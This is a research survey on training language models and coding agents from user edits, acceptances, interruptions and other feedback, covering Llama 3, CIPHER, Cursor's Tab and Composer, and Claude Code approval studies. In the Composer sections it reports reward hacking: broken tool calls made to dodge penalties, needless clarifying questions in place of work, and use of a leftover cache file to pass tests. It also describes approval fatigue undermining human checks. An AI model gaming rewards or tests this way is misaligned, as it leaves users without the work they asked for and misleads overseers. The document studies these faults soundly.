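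## Edits to a language model's text: one correction used in three ways

When a person edits a language model's draft, the software has both versions of the text, so it does not have to predict a path as PPL does or keep the policy running as PHIL does. Meta collected such edits for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators first chose the better of two replies, as they had for Llama 2. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen reply, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some requests therefore had three ranked replies, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings.

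Meta used edits in a second way when it taught the model to search the web and run code. Annotators compared two possible messages at each step, and if both had major problems, they edited one of them. The software put the chosen or edited message into the conversation, and the model continued from there. With only a preference label, the model would have had to continue from the better of two bad messages. The edit let it continue from a corrected one, much as a person can take control of a robot to put it back on course.

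Meta does not report how many replies the annotators edited, or how well the model would have performed without the edits. Llama 3 is good evidence that a developer can add edits to a large preference-labelling operation, but it doesn't show how much the edits helped.

### Inferring a user's preferences from past edits

Meta's annotators edited replies because it was their job, whereas people who use a writing assistant edit drafts because they need the text. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested whether an assistant could learn from such edits. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured over-optimisation.) They left the language model, GPT-4, unchanged, because retraining it for every user would be expensive and could undo the results of its safety testing. Their method, CIPHER, builds up written descriptions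 of what the user seems to want:

1. For each new document, software finds up to five similar earlier ones and the preferences it inferred from them.
2. GPT-4 merges these into one description, such as a wish for short bullet points, and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft. The edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the edited text, serves as the cost.
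4. If the cost exceeds a small limit, GPT-4 describes a preference that would explain the edit. Otherwise, the software keeps the description it has just used.

GPT-4 also played the user. It had a fixed set of preferences for each type of document, and the assistant had to work out the type itself. Over 200 rounds, the simulated user changed an average of 241 tokens per summary when the assistant learned nothing and 165 when it used CIPHER. For emails, the average fell from 156 to 42. When the assistant knew the true preferences, the averages were 33 for summaries and 9 for emails. When it inferred one preference for all documents from the early edits, summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all, so a preference inferred from edits to one kind of text can be wrong for another.

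Seven raters compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the best competing method, and a majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. Three other people were given some of the summaries to edit and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged. But Gao and colleagues had told them which preferences to apply, so the test did not show what the editors would have changed for their own purposes.

### The three training signals in one email

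Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, two of whom had worked on CIPHER, use edits to retrain the model itself. Suppose Anna asks for an email declining a meeting, and then edits the draft:

- Draft: "I cannot attend the budget meeting on Thursday. Regards, Anna"
- Edited version: "I cannot attend the budget meeting on Thursday, sorry. Is Friday possible? Regards, Anna"

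The log now contains the request $x$, the draft $y$ and the edited email $y'$. A developer can treat the edited email as a demonstration and train the policy to maximise

$$\log \pi(y'\mid x)$$

All 14 words of the edited email count, including the ten that the model wrote itself.

The developer can also treat the edit as a preference for $y'$ over $y$ and maximise

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

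which is the direct preference loss with its sign reversed. Both emails start with the same eight words, and the probabilities of these words cancel. The policy therefore learns only from the point where Anna made her first change.

Finally, the size of the edit can serve as a cost. Anna inserted four words into a draft of ten, so the cost $c$ is 0.4. A cost model $f$ learns to predict this number from the request and the draft by minimising $(f(x,y)-c)^2$. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that minimises

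$$\bar f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

on average over its own drafts. Here $\bar f$ is a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost model. Of all the cost models that fit the data about equally well, it uses whichever predicts the highest cost, so that the policy gains nothing from drafts about which the data say little. The cost model never sees the words that Anna added.

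Edit distance measures how much the user changed, which can differ greatly from how much the change mattered. If the draft had named the wrong day, correcting it would have produced an edit distance of 0.1, a quarter of the distance for the apology and the new date, although the wrong day could do more harm.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested how well edit distance tracks what a simulated user wants. They gave writing models different subsets of the user's preferences and compared the accuracy of each subset with the resulting edit distance. On the tasks from the CIPHER study, the correlation was −0.43, where −1 would be perfect. On their own tasks, where the user writes a separate text instead of editing the draft, it was close to zero. Scores from a language model that checked the text against each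 preference tracked accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.73. However, a language model also judged the accuracy of the preferences in that comparison, which may have raised the figure.

### What has to be true of the users

To prove anything about learning from edits, Misra and colleagues have to assume something about how people edit. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, meaning the one that best balances low editing cost against drift from the original model. The main assumption is

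$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The assumption is that if the best policy is four times as likely to write the email with an apology as without one, users add the apology to a draft without it four times as often as they delete it from a draft with it. The pairs of drafts and edits then follow the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using the direct preference loss even though a person wrote part of one text in each pair. The researchers construct an example in which the assumption holds, but do not test it on real edits.

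They also assume that a user editing any draft has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of producing the best possible text in a single edit. The value of $\gamma$ matters most for imitation. Taken together, the edited texts are at most $1-\gamma$ times as far from the best policy's texts as the drafts were. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, editing removes at least four fifths of the distance, but if it is 0.1, nine tenths may remain. Collecting more edits of the same model's drafts does not reduce the remaining distance, because the policy learns to imitate texts that users have only partly fixed.

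A developer can get closer by retraining the policy and collecting edits of its new drafts. Each round again multiplies the distance by at most $1-\gamma$, apart from errors in training. At $\gamma=0.1$, it takes 22 rounds to guarantee that less than a tenth of the original distance is left. DAgger and Meta's weekly batches also relied on fresh data, but they needed it because the policy reached new situations.

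In theory, the preference loss can approach the best policy even if every edit is partial, because it uses only the direction of the change. The number of edits it needs depends on coverage, or how well the logged pairs distinguish between the policies that training might produce. Learning from cost works best when the original model already writes good texts fairly often and the cost is a simple function of the text. Its guarantee does not require the equation about users. With any of the three methods, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many edits.

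### Combining the signals

Since each method has different weaknesses, Misra and colleagues also train a policy on two of the signals at once. They add an imitation term to the direct preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$, in which the edited text is the preferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}-\lambda\log\pi(y'\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. PPL combines the same two terms for driving. Meta added the imitation term with a weight of 0.2 when it trained Llama 3 on preference pairs, to keep the preferred replies from becoming less probable.

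The best method depends on the users, whom the developer may not know in advance. The researchers therefore also keep several trained policies and let software choose between them while people use the assistant. For request number $t$, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the software has used that policy, $C$ is the total cost of the edits that followed and $\alpha$ sets how much it experiments. The square root favours policies that it has rarely tried. Suppose that after 40 emails one policy has written 25, with an average of 30 changed tokens, and another has written 15, with an average of 45. For the 41st email, with $\alpha=150$, the value used in the experiments, their scores are −27.8 and −29.6, so the software tries the second policy again despite its worse average. Choosing in this way requires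 no retraining, and every new edit helps.

### Results with simulated users

The experiments used summaries and emails like those in the CIPHER study. The assistant was a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and another language model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion, played the user. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from a thorough user, who applied every preference, and the same numbers from a partial user, who applied only a random selection each time. They tested all the policies on 200 new requests with the thorough user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

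| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference loss | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked less well when the edits were partial, and on summaries it barely helped. The preference loss worked equally well on emails with partial and thorough edits, but on thoroughly edited summaries it made the policy worse than before training. Policies trained with the preference loss, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to cut off the repetitions.

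Combining the two signals made a large difference for summaries but not for emails. Choosing between policies was not the best option in any column. Misra and colleagues recommend it because its worst shortfall from the best method was the smallest, at 0.159, but the combined loss was almost as good, at 0.161. They did not run the cost-based training, because it was too difficult to implement, so they used the cost only to choose between policies and to measure results.

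All these users were language models following written preferences. They never got tired of editing, missed a mistake or gave up on a draft. The ranking stayed much the same when a different language model played the user, but that is only weak evidence that it would hold with human users.

### Edits by human translators

Translation offers better evidence, because people have long corrected machine translations before publication. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a language model on 7,000 corrected translations into German and 9,290 into Russian. They argue that these corrections are more reliable than choices between two translations, because an editor tries to write a better version, while a labeller may have to choose between two texts that are good in different ways.

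Imitating the edited texts first and then training on a combined loss gave the best results. On an automatic quality score out of 100, this method scored 94.8 for Russian, compared with 93.6 for imitation alone and 72.9 for a preference loss alone. The original model often translated its own instructions instead of the text, and a preference loss that only makes one text more probable than another does not necessarily make either likely. The final model's translations scored slightly higher than the human edits (93.8). This suggests that edits need not limit a model to the editors' level, though people did not judge the translations.

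Old edits can be harder to use. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had a large stock of corrections to translations by earlier systems. Their new model already translated better than most of the corrected texts, which still followed the old systems' wording. The corrected texts improved on the new model's translations mainly in a few respects, such as style. Training the model to imitate 24,000 English-to-Hindi corrections raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points. Training on the same corrections with the standard direct preference loss lowered the share by 0.4 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

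Their own method raised it by 14.9 points. The method tends to make both the old draft and its correction less probable, with a stronger effect on the draft, so the model learns the direction of the correction without copying the result. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less probable, and limits how much each token's prediction may change. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points, although accuracy fell by 3.5. For Turkish, where the researchers had not selected the edits for style, the gain was only 4.6 points.

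### Whether edits come free

Misra and colleagues describe user edits as freely generated, and assume their quality is reasonable because users have a stake in the result. The developer saves the annotators' wages. At the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues gave for a human preference label, 20,000 labels would cost $13,400. But edits are free only if someone would have edited the text anyway. Amazon's pipeline handles millions of segments a month, and Dhaipule and colleagues call collecting new edits for every model "prohibitively expensive". The developer can also send labellers the pairs from which a reward model would learn most, but it cannot choose which drafts people correct.

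A user who needs the email has a good reason to get the date right, but less reason to perfect the text. If Anna is in a hurry and sends the curt draft unchanged, the log records no edits, just as it would for a perfect draft. Training by imitation then teaches the policy to write that draft again, while the preference loss provides no training signal because the two texts are identical. In Berger and colleagues' data, editors left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. The Russian drafts needed far less correction overall, so many of the unchanged ones were probably good, but a log doesn't show whether an editor approved of a draft or just didn't care enough to change it.

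Drafts that users abandon are a bigger problem. Misra and colleagues assume that every draft leads to an edited text, even if the edit is empty. If Anna closes the window and writes her email elsewhere, the log may contain no final text, and software that records this as an empty edit would give the draft the best possible score, however bad it was. Dropping these cases is safer, but then the training data include only drafts that users thought worth keeping. A developer would need to record whether the user sent the text, and even then could not tell whether an unsent draft was bad or the email was no longer needed, for example because a meeting was cancelled.

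Other edits are correct but can lead a model to learn the wrong rule. Anna proposed Friday because she was free that day, but a model that cannot see her calendar may learn to propose Friday to everybody. The edit still fixes this email, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge of Anna's calendar that it would need for the next one. Pooling edits from many users would average out some of these accidental patterns, but it would also lose individual preferences.

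The draft also influences what people write. Dhaipule and colleagues found corrections that kept the old systems' phrasing, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues make the same criticism of the CIPHER tasks. In their alternative, the user writes the whole text without a draft, and the assistant repeatedly revises its description of the user's preferences until its attempts resemble that text. With simulated users, this worked 33% better than CIPHER. But writing a whole text is less convenient for the user than correcting a draft. Comparing the same user's edits of two very different drafts would show how strong the influence is without requiring a full text each time.

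Privacy limits how much of this material a developer should use. The logs that Misra and colleagues have in mind can include the document a user is working on and information from their calendar. That context would help a model understand why Anna chose Friday, but it may also contain details about colleagues who never agreed to their use. Imitation is especially risky because it makes the exact words of the edited text more probable, including any names. CIPHER stores less, keeping a numerical representation of each document and a description of the inferred preference, which the user can read and correct. Unlike a paid annotator, someone fixing an email may not know that the developer will train on what they write, so the developer would have to ask permission. The people who agree may edit differently from those who refuse. These problems did not arise in the experiments with simulated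 users.

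## Cursor and coding agents: learning from users who accept, reject or stop the model

The maker of a code editor can learn more about what happens to a model's output than the maker of a writing assistant can, because programmers keep working in the same files. The editor can record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and whether the code is still there later. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in language models, trains two of its models on such records. The results below come from Cursor's own posts, and nobody has independently checked the figures.

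### Tab: a reward for accepting, a penalty for rejecting

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change while they type. The editor shows the change as a suggestion, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on typing. Jain and two colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

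$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is $0.30-0.15=+0.15$, so the model should make it. At 10%, the expected reward is $0.075-0.225=-0.15$, so showing nothing is better. The break-even point is 25%.

The model must receive a higher reward for making no suggestion than for making one that is rejected. If rejections carried no penalty, even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance would have a positive expected reward, and training would teach the model to interrupt constantly. If Cursor rewarded only a high acceptance rate, the model would learn to make only suggestions that were almost certain to be accepted. A developer can choose any balance between these extremes by setting a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection. If making no suggestion earns zero, a suggestion has a positive expected reward when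 its chance of acceptance is above $b/(a+b)$. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

Training then changes the policy in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ what the model did and $R$ the reward. Accepted suggestions become more probable and rejected ones less. A reward of zero changes nothing by itself, so in this simple version the model learns to stay silent only because silence takes over the probability that rejected suggestions lose.

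This method needs no reward model, because users respond directly to the suggestions. But the formula holds only for suggestions from the current policy, so every update makes the existing data out of date. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas Meta's rounds for Llama 2 took a week.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Users can accept or reject a suggestion only when Tab shows one, but even if just one request in a hundred led to a response, Cursor would collect as many responses in eight and a half hours as Meta collected comparisons for the whole of Llama 2. Cursor doesn't have to pay labellers for these responses, but users have to see some unwanted suggestions so that the model can learn which ones they reject.

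The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor's competitor GitHub achieved something similar without training on acceptances, using a method it describes in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. Its model learned first from volunteers' recorded editing sessions, then from the scores a large language model gave its suggestions. In a live test, the November 2025 version showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. This shows that AI feedback can produce gains of this kind, but not which company's method is better, because the two started from different models. GitHub still relied on users' responses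 to choose between versions. Over the summer it tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the version from May.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works on whole tasks. It reads files, changes code and runs commands over many steps before the programmer replies. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, pointed out in March 2026, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use:

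1. People work with the current version, producing billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software turns their responses into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through automatic tests and releases it if it has not become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is on-policy. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and the post gives no margin of error. The comparison also measured the same kinds of user response that Cursor turns into rewards, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's live test of the GPT-4o update.

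Independent data suggest that code survival is a doubtful measure of quality. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Of the code agents wrote, 59% survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 56% where people wrote some of it too. But a security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the commits written almost entirely by agents. Users may have kept more of that code because they checked it less carefully.

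### Two faults in Composer's reward

Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making a broken call, and it learned to do so during training. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

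The other fault led Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it faced no penalty for code it had not written, so asking was safer. Its editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab can also avoid one by making no suggestion, but then the programmer carries on typing, whereas a programmer who has asked an agent to fix a bug gets nothing from a broken tool call.

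Clarifying questions are harder to reward correctly because some are useful. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which programmers objected to what an agent did. The agent had misread the request in 27% of them, and in 44% of those cases the user had left out something important. A reward that penalized every question would make such misunderstandings more common.

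Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed when a model trains on real users, because people who need working code are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, and that every exploit then serves as a bug report. This works for faults that users notice and object to. They would notice a broken tool call, but they can mistake a single unnecessary question for care. Cursor's monitoring revealed the pattern of unnecessary questions.

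Simulated tasks with automatic checks have the same weakness. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, partly on tasks in which a feature had been deleted from a program and the model had to write it again. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover a deleted function's signature. The tests that served as the reward could not distinguish this from a solution written without the cache file.

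### What each user action tells the developer

All these signals are implicit feedback, but only some of them change what the agent does or delivers:

| What the user does | Kind of feedback | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggestion | Resembles a rating | It was good enough to use |
| Ignores a suggestion | Resembles a rating | It was not wanted at that moment |
| Deletes or reverts code | Intervention | This code was unwanted, but not what to write instead |
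| Rewrites code | Intervention (an edit) | A version the user prefers |
| Stops the agent | Intervention | The user wanted it to stop, for whatever reason |
| Complains in a reply | Judgement, often with an instruction | What went wrong, if the user explains it |

Programmers who accept, reject or stop a coding model are not being paid to compare two outputs. Accepting a suggestion resembles giving a thumbs-up, but the programmer then has to work with the code. This makes careless approval less likely, though it clearly still happens.

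Users of coding agents rarely correct the code themselves. In Baumann and colleagues' data, they deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote and rewrote only a few per cent of it. More often, they told the agent what to change. A developer who wanted to train a model on corrected code, as with corrected emails, would therefore have few examples but many written complaints.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on users' replies. It separates evaluative signals in the replies from directive ones, which show how the last action should have been different. Directive signals contain more information but are rarer, so the method uses both.

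A developer must also be able to observe the user's action. Tang and colleagues worked from chat logs, which do not show when a programmer discards the agent's code or fixes it by hand without saying so. Cursor can observe what happens in its own editor.

### Finding the mistake in a long run

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anybody judges the result, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. This is known as the credit assignment problem. Composer 2 sometimes summarises its own work so that it can keep going when a task exceeds the amount of text it can process at once. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), training applied the final reward to every token in such a run, including the summaries. Training therefore made mistakes in good runs more probable and good steps in bad runs less probable. These errors can average out, but only over a large number of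 runs.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives an example. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, gets the error message "Tool not found" and continues correctly. The mistake hardly affects the final result, so the final reward says almost nothing about it. Cursor deals with such mistakes separately:

1. It inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
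2. The model calculates the probabilities of its next words with the hint in place. The nonexistent tool is now less probable and a valid one more so.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only.

Suppose the model gave the nonexistent tool a probability of 60% without the hint and 5% with it. Training then pushes the 60% down towards 5%, while the ordinary reward trains the rest of the run. The target comes from the model's own output with the hint, so nobody has to write the correct action.

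The hint is a correction given after the fact. It applies to a particular moment, as an intervention does, but it isn't an intervention because it doesn't change what the agent delivered. The expert in DAgger also gives answers after the fact for particular moments, but the expert has to supply the action, whereas a hint only has to be good enough for the model to find a better action.

Cursor has not published a test that isolates the effect of hints, but *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) tested a similar method called HINT, in which a model learns from a teacher model that has seen a diagnosis of what went wrong in a particular turn. Training directly on the corrected action did 5.8 points worse. One reason is that a corrected action can itself be wrong, and a model that imitates it copies the error, as robots do when they are trained on clumsy takeovers.

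### How often people approve and interrupt agents

People can also step in while an agent is working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users originally had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.

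Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks.

A developer who treated each of these interruptions as a penalty, as RLIF does with robots, would sometimes penalize the agent when it hadn't made a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stopped the agent in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in at least 19%, the reason didn't imply a mistake, such as when users wanted to do the next step themselves or changed the requirements. Claude classified the reasons, so these percentages are rough.

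Users in SWE-chat objected more often after a turn than during it. They interrupted 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Anthropic, by contrast, found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic's data cover a far wider range of users than SWE-chat, whose participants chose to publish their sessions.

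Many companies decide when a human must intervene instead of leaving the timing to the user. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents for fields such as banking and corporate services. Of 60 agents in use or on trial, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human had to step in, and 47% for fewer than five. Developers set these limits to keep the agents reliable, so the figures do not measure how often agents make mistakes. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks. The survey ended in October 2025, and the limits may well be looser now.

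### When approval becomes a habit

Users who often approve an agent's actions produce many judgements, but not necessarily useful ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. A yes-or-no answer that is the same 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information on average, compared with up to one bit for a choice between two equally good drafts. A developer would learn much more from the rare refusals than from the approvals.

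Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's announcement that tested whether people were still paying attention. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software checks the actions instead of the user, would have blocked 89%.

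Unlike the Pong overseer, the developers had their own task to finish and many safe requests to click through. Asking people to approve everything therefore seems a poor way to prevent harm. Willison agrees that it is worse than auto mode, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands and calls for independent confirmation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that stop less often get more work done.

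### Why long runs are expensive to judge

People could judge Atari clips and chat replies quickly because they were short. A coding agent's run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the reading speed assumed for Llama 2's replies, reading 200,000 tokens would take about 14 hours, and comparing two runs of that length would take twice as long.

A programmer judges code by looking at the finished changes, trying the program and running its tests, which may take only a few minutes. But the labeller can save time this way only by giving up information that the model's developer needs, because a single verdict covers hundreds of decisions and doesn't identify which were wrong.

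The mistake usually comes well before the last steps of a run, which a reviewer would check first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Somebody who noticed the error early could have saved most of the work that followed, which a label given at the end cannot do.

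The runs also take longer to produce. A second chat reply takes seconds to generate, but a second attempt at a long task may take as long as the first. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives 5 to 30 minutes for a research agent's run, and argues that evaluators should therefore write down what went wrong instead of giving only a score. They have already worked it out, so writing it down takes little time compared with the run. This assumes that the evaluator has traced the fault, not just noticed that the program doesn't work.

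Intervening also still takes a person's time and attention. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can easily watch it. But by early 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who watches a whole turn of that length to catch one early mistake is doing the same job as someone supervising a robot.

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This helps when the result is easy to check and the user would check it anyway. The final verdict is then more reliable, but it does not show where the model went wrong.

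Some mistakes produce an error message, such as "Tool not found", that marks the exact step where the agent went wrong, so Cursor can attach a hint there automatically. When the agent misreads a request, there is no error message, so a person or another model has to find the step before a hint can correct it.

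## Feedback types compared on the same task

Llama 2 learned from comparisons, π*0.6 from takeovers, and Cursor's models from what programmers did with the code. These systems differed in both task and feedback, so nobody can tell from them which kind of feedback taught more. A few researchers have kept the task the same and changed only the feedback, mostly in small simulated worlds. They first needed one mathematical description of every kind of feedback.

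### Every piece of feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any act of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody lists the options. A labeller who compares two clips chooses between them. Someone with an emergency stop chooses between stopping the robot and letting it carry on. A person who pushes a robot arm onto a better path chooses from all the paths they could have pushed it onto.

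Each option stands for a stretch of behaviour, or trajectory. For the emergency stop, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a trajectory in which the robot simply stays where it halted. If $r(c)$ is the reward of the trajectory that belongs to option $c$, the person chooses that option with probability

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

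where $\mathcal C$ is the set of options. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one, and has nothing to do with the drift penalty. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the best option. With two options and $\beta=1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

One reward model can therefore learn from both labels and interventions. But the developer has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal C$, and usually has no record of what else the person considered when making a correction.

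### One correction, two readings

Suppose a kitchen robot carries coffee past a laptop. Its owner cares about speed and about the cup's distance from the laptop, with weights $s$ and $1-s$. The developer doesn't know $s$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Three paths score as follows:

| Path | Speed | Distance from laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned by the robot | 3 | 1 | $3s+(1-s)$ |
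| Slightly further out | 2 | 3 | $2s+3(1-s)$ |
| Wide detour | 0 | 4 | $4(1-s)$ |

The owner watches videos of the first two paths and prefers the second. If she always picks the better option, then $2s+3(1-s)\ge 3s+(1-s)$, so the weight on speed, $s$, is at most $\tfrac23$.

Suppose she instead pushes the arm from the first path onto the second. If the developer assumes she rejected only the robot's plan, the correction rules out the same weights as the comparison. If the developer assumes she also rejected the wide detour, then $2s+3(1-s)\ge4(1-s)$, so $s\ge\tfrac13$ and the correction leaves only the middle third.

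The developer learns more from the correction under the second reading, but that reading may be wrong. An owner with $s=0.2$ would give the second path 2.8 and the detour 3.2. She might still have stopped pushing once the coffee looked safe, in which case the developer would rule out her true weight.

A choice from $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so a comparison carries one bit and a choice among 1,000 paths carries about ten. How much information a correction carries therefore depends on how many alternatives the person considered. Methods for learning from edits make different assumptions about this. The preference loss assumes only that the edited email is better than the draft, while imitation treats it as the email the model should have written.

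With a realistic $\beta$, a single choice doesn't completely rule out any set of weights. At $\beta=1$, an owner who cares only about speed would choose the second path over the first 27% of the time. The developer needs several choices before the weights become clear.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten tasks. In six of the tasks, a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid learns to move. Three others are driving tasks, and one uses a robot arm. The feedback came from software standing in for a human labeller, with access to each task's true reward and to expert policies that the researchers had already trained.

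| Feedback | What the simulated labeller provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's attempt from the starting point of a weaker stretch |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

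The stretches of behaviour lasted up to 50 steps, and the software produced about 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback. For each kind, the researchers trained a reward model and then trained a policy on that model's scores. They turned corrections into pairs in which the expert's attempt is preferred to the original, and demonstrations into pairs in which the demonstration is preferred to random behaviour.

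Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer, a task in which a jointed body learns to swim. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. In three tasks, some policies did as well as the experts. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, they fell well short of policies trained on the true reward.

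When Metz and colleagues cut the number of labels, performance fell more with ratings and descriptions than with comparisons. The test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers had derived the rating scale and the groups from the full dataset and did not redo this for the smaller ones.

The researchers also added random errors to the rewards behind the labels, with a spread of 0.1 to 3 times the full range of rewards. They kept the resulting rewards within that range, which made the actual errors smaller than these figures imply. For comparisons, the errors mostly reversed labels on pairs whose rewards were close. Descriptions were the most robust to errors. Their results changed a lot only in Swimmer, where the policy improved. Moderate errors sometimes improved policies trained on other kinds of feedback too, especially corrections, perhaps because they kept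 the reward model from overfitting to nearly identical pairs.

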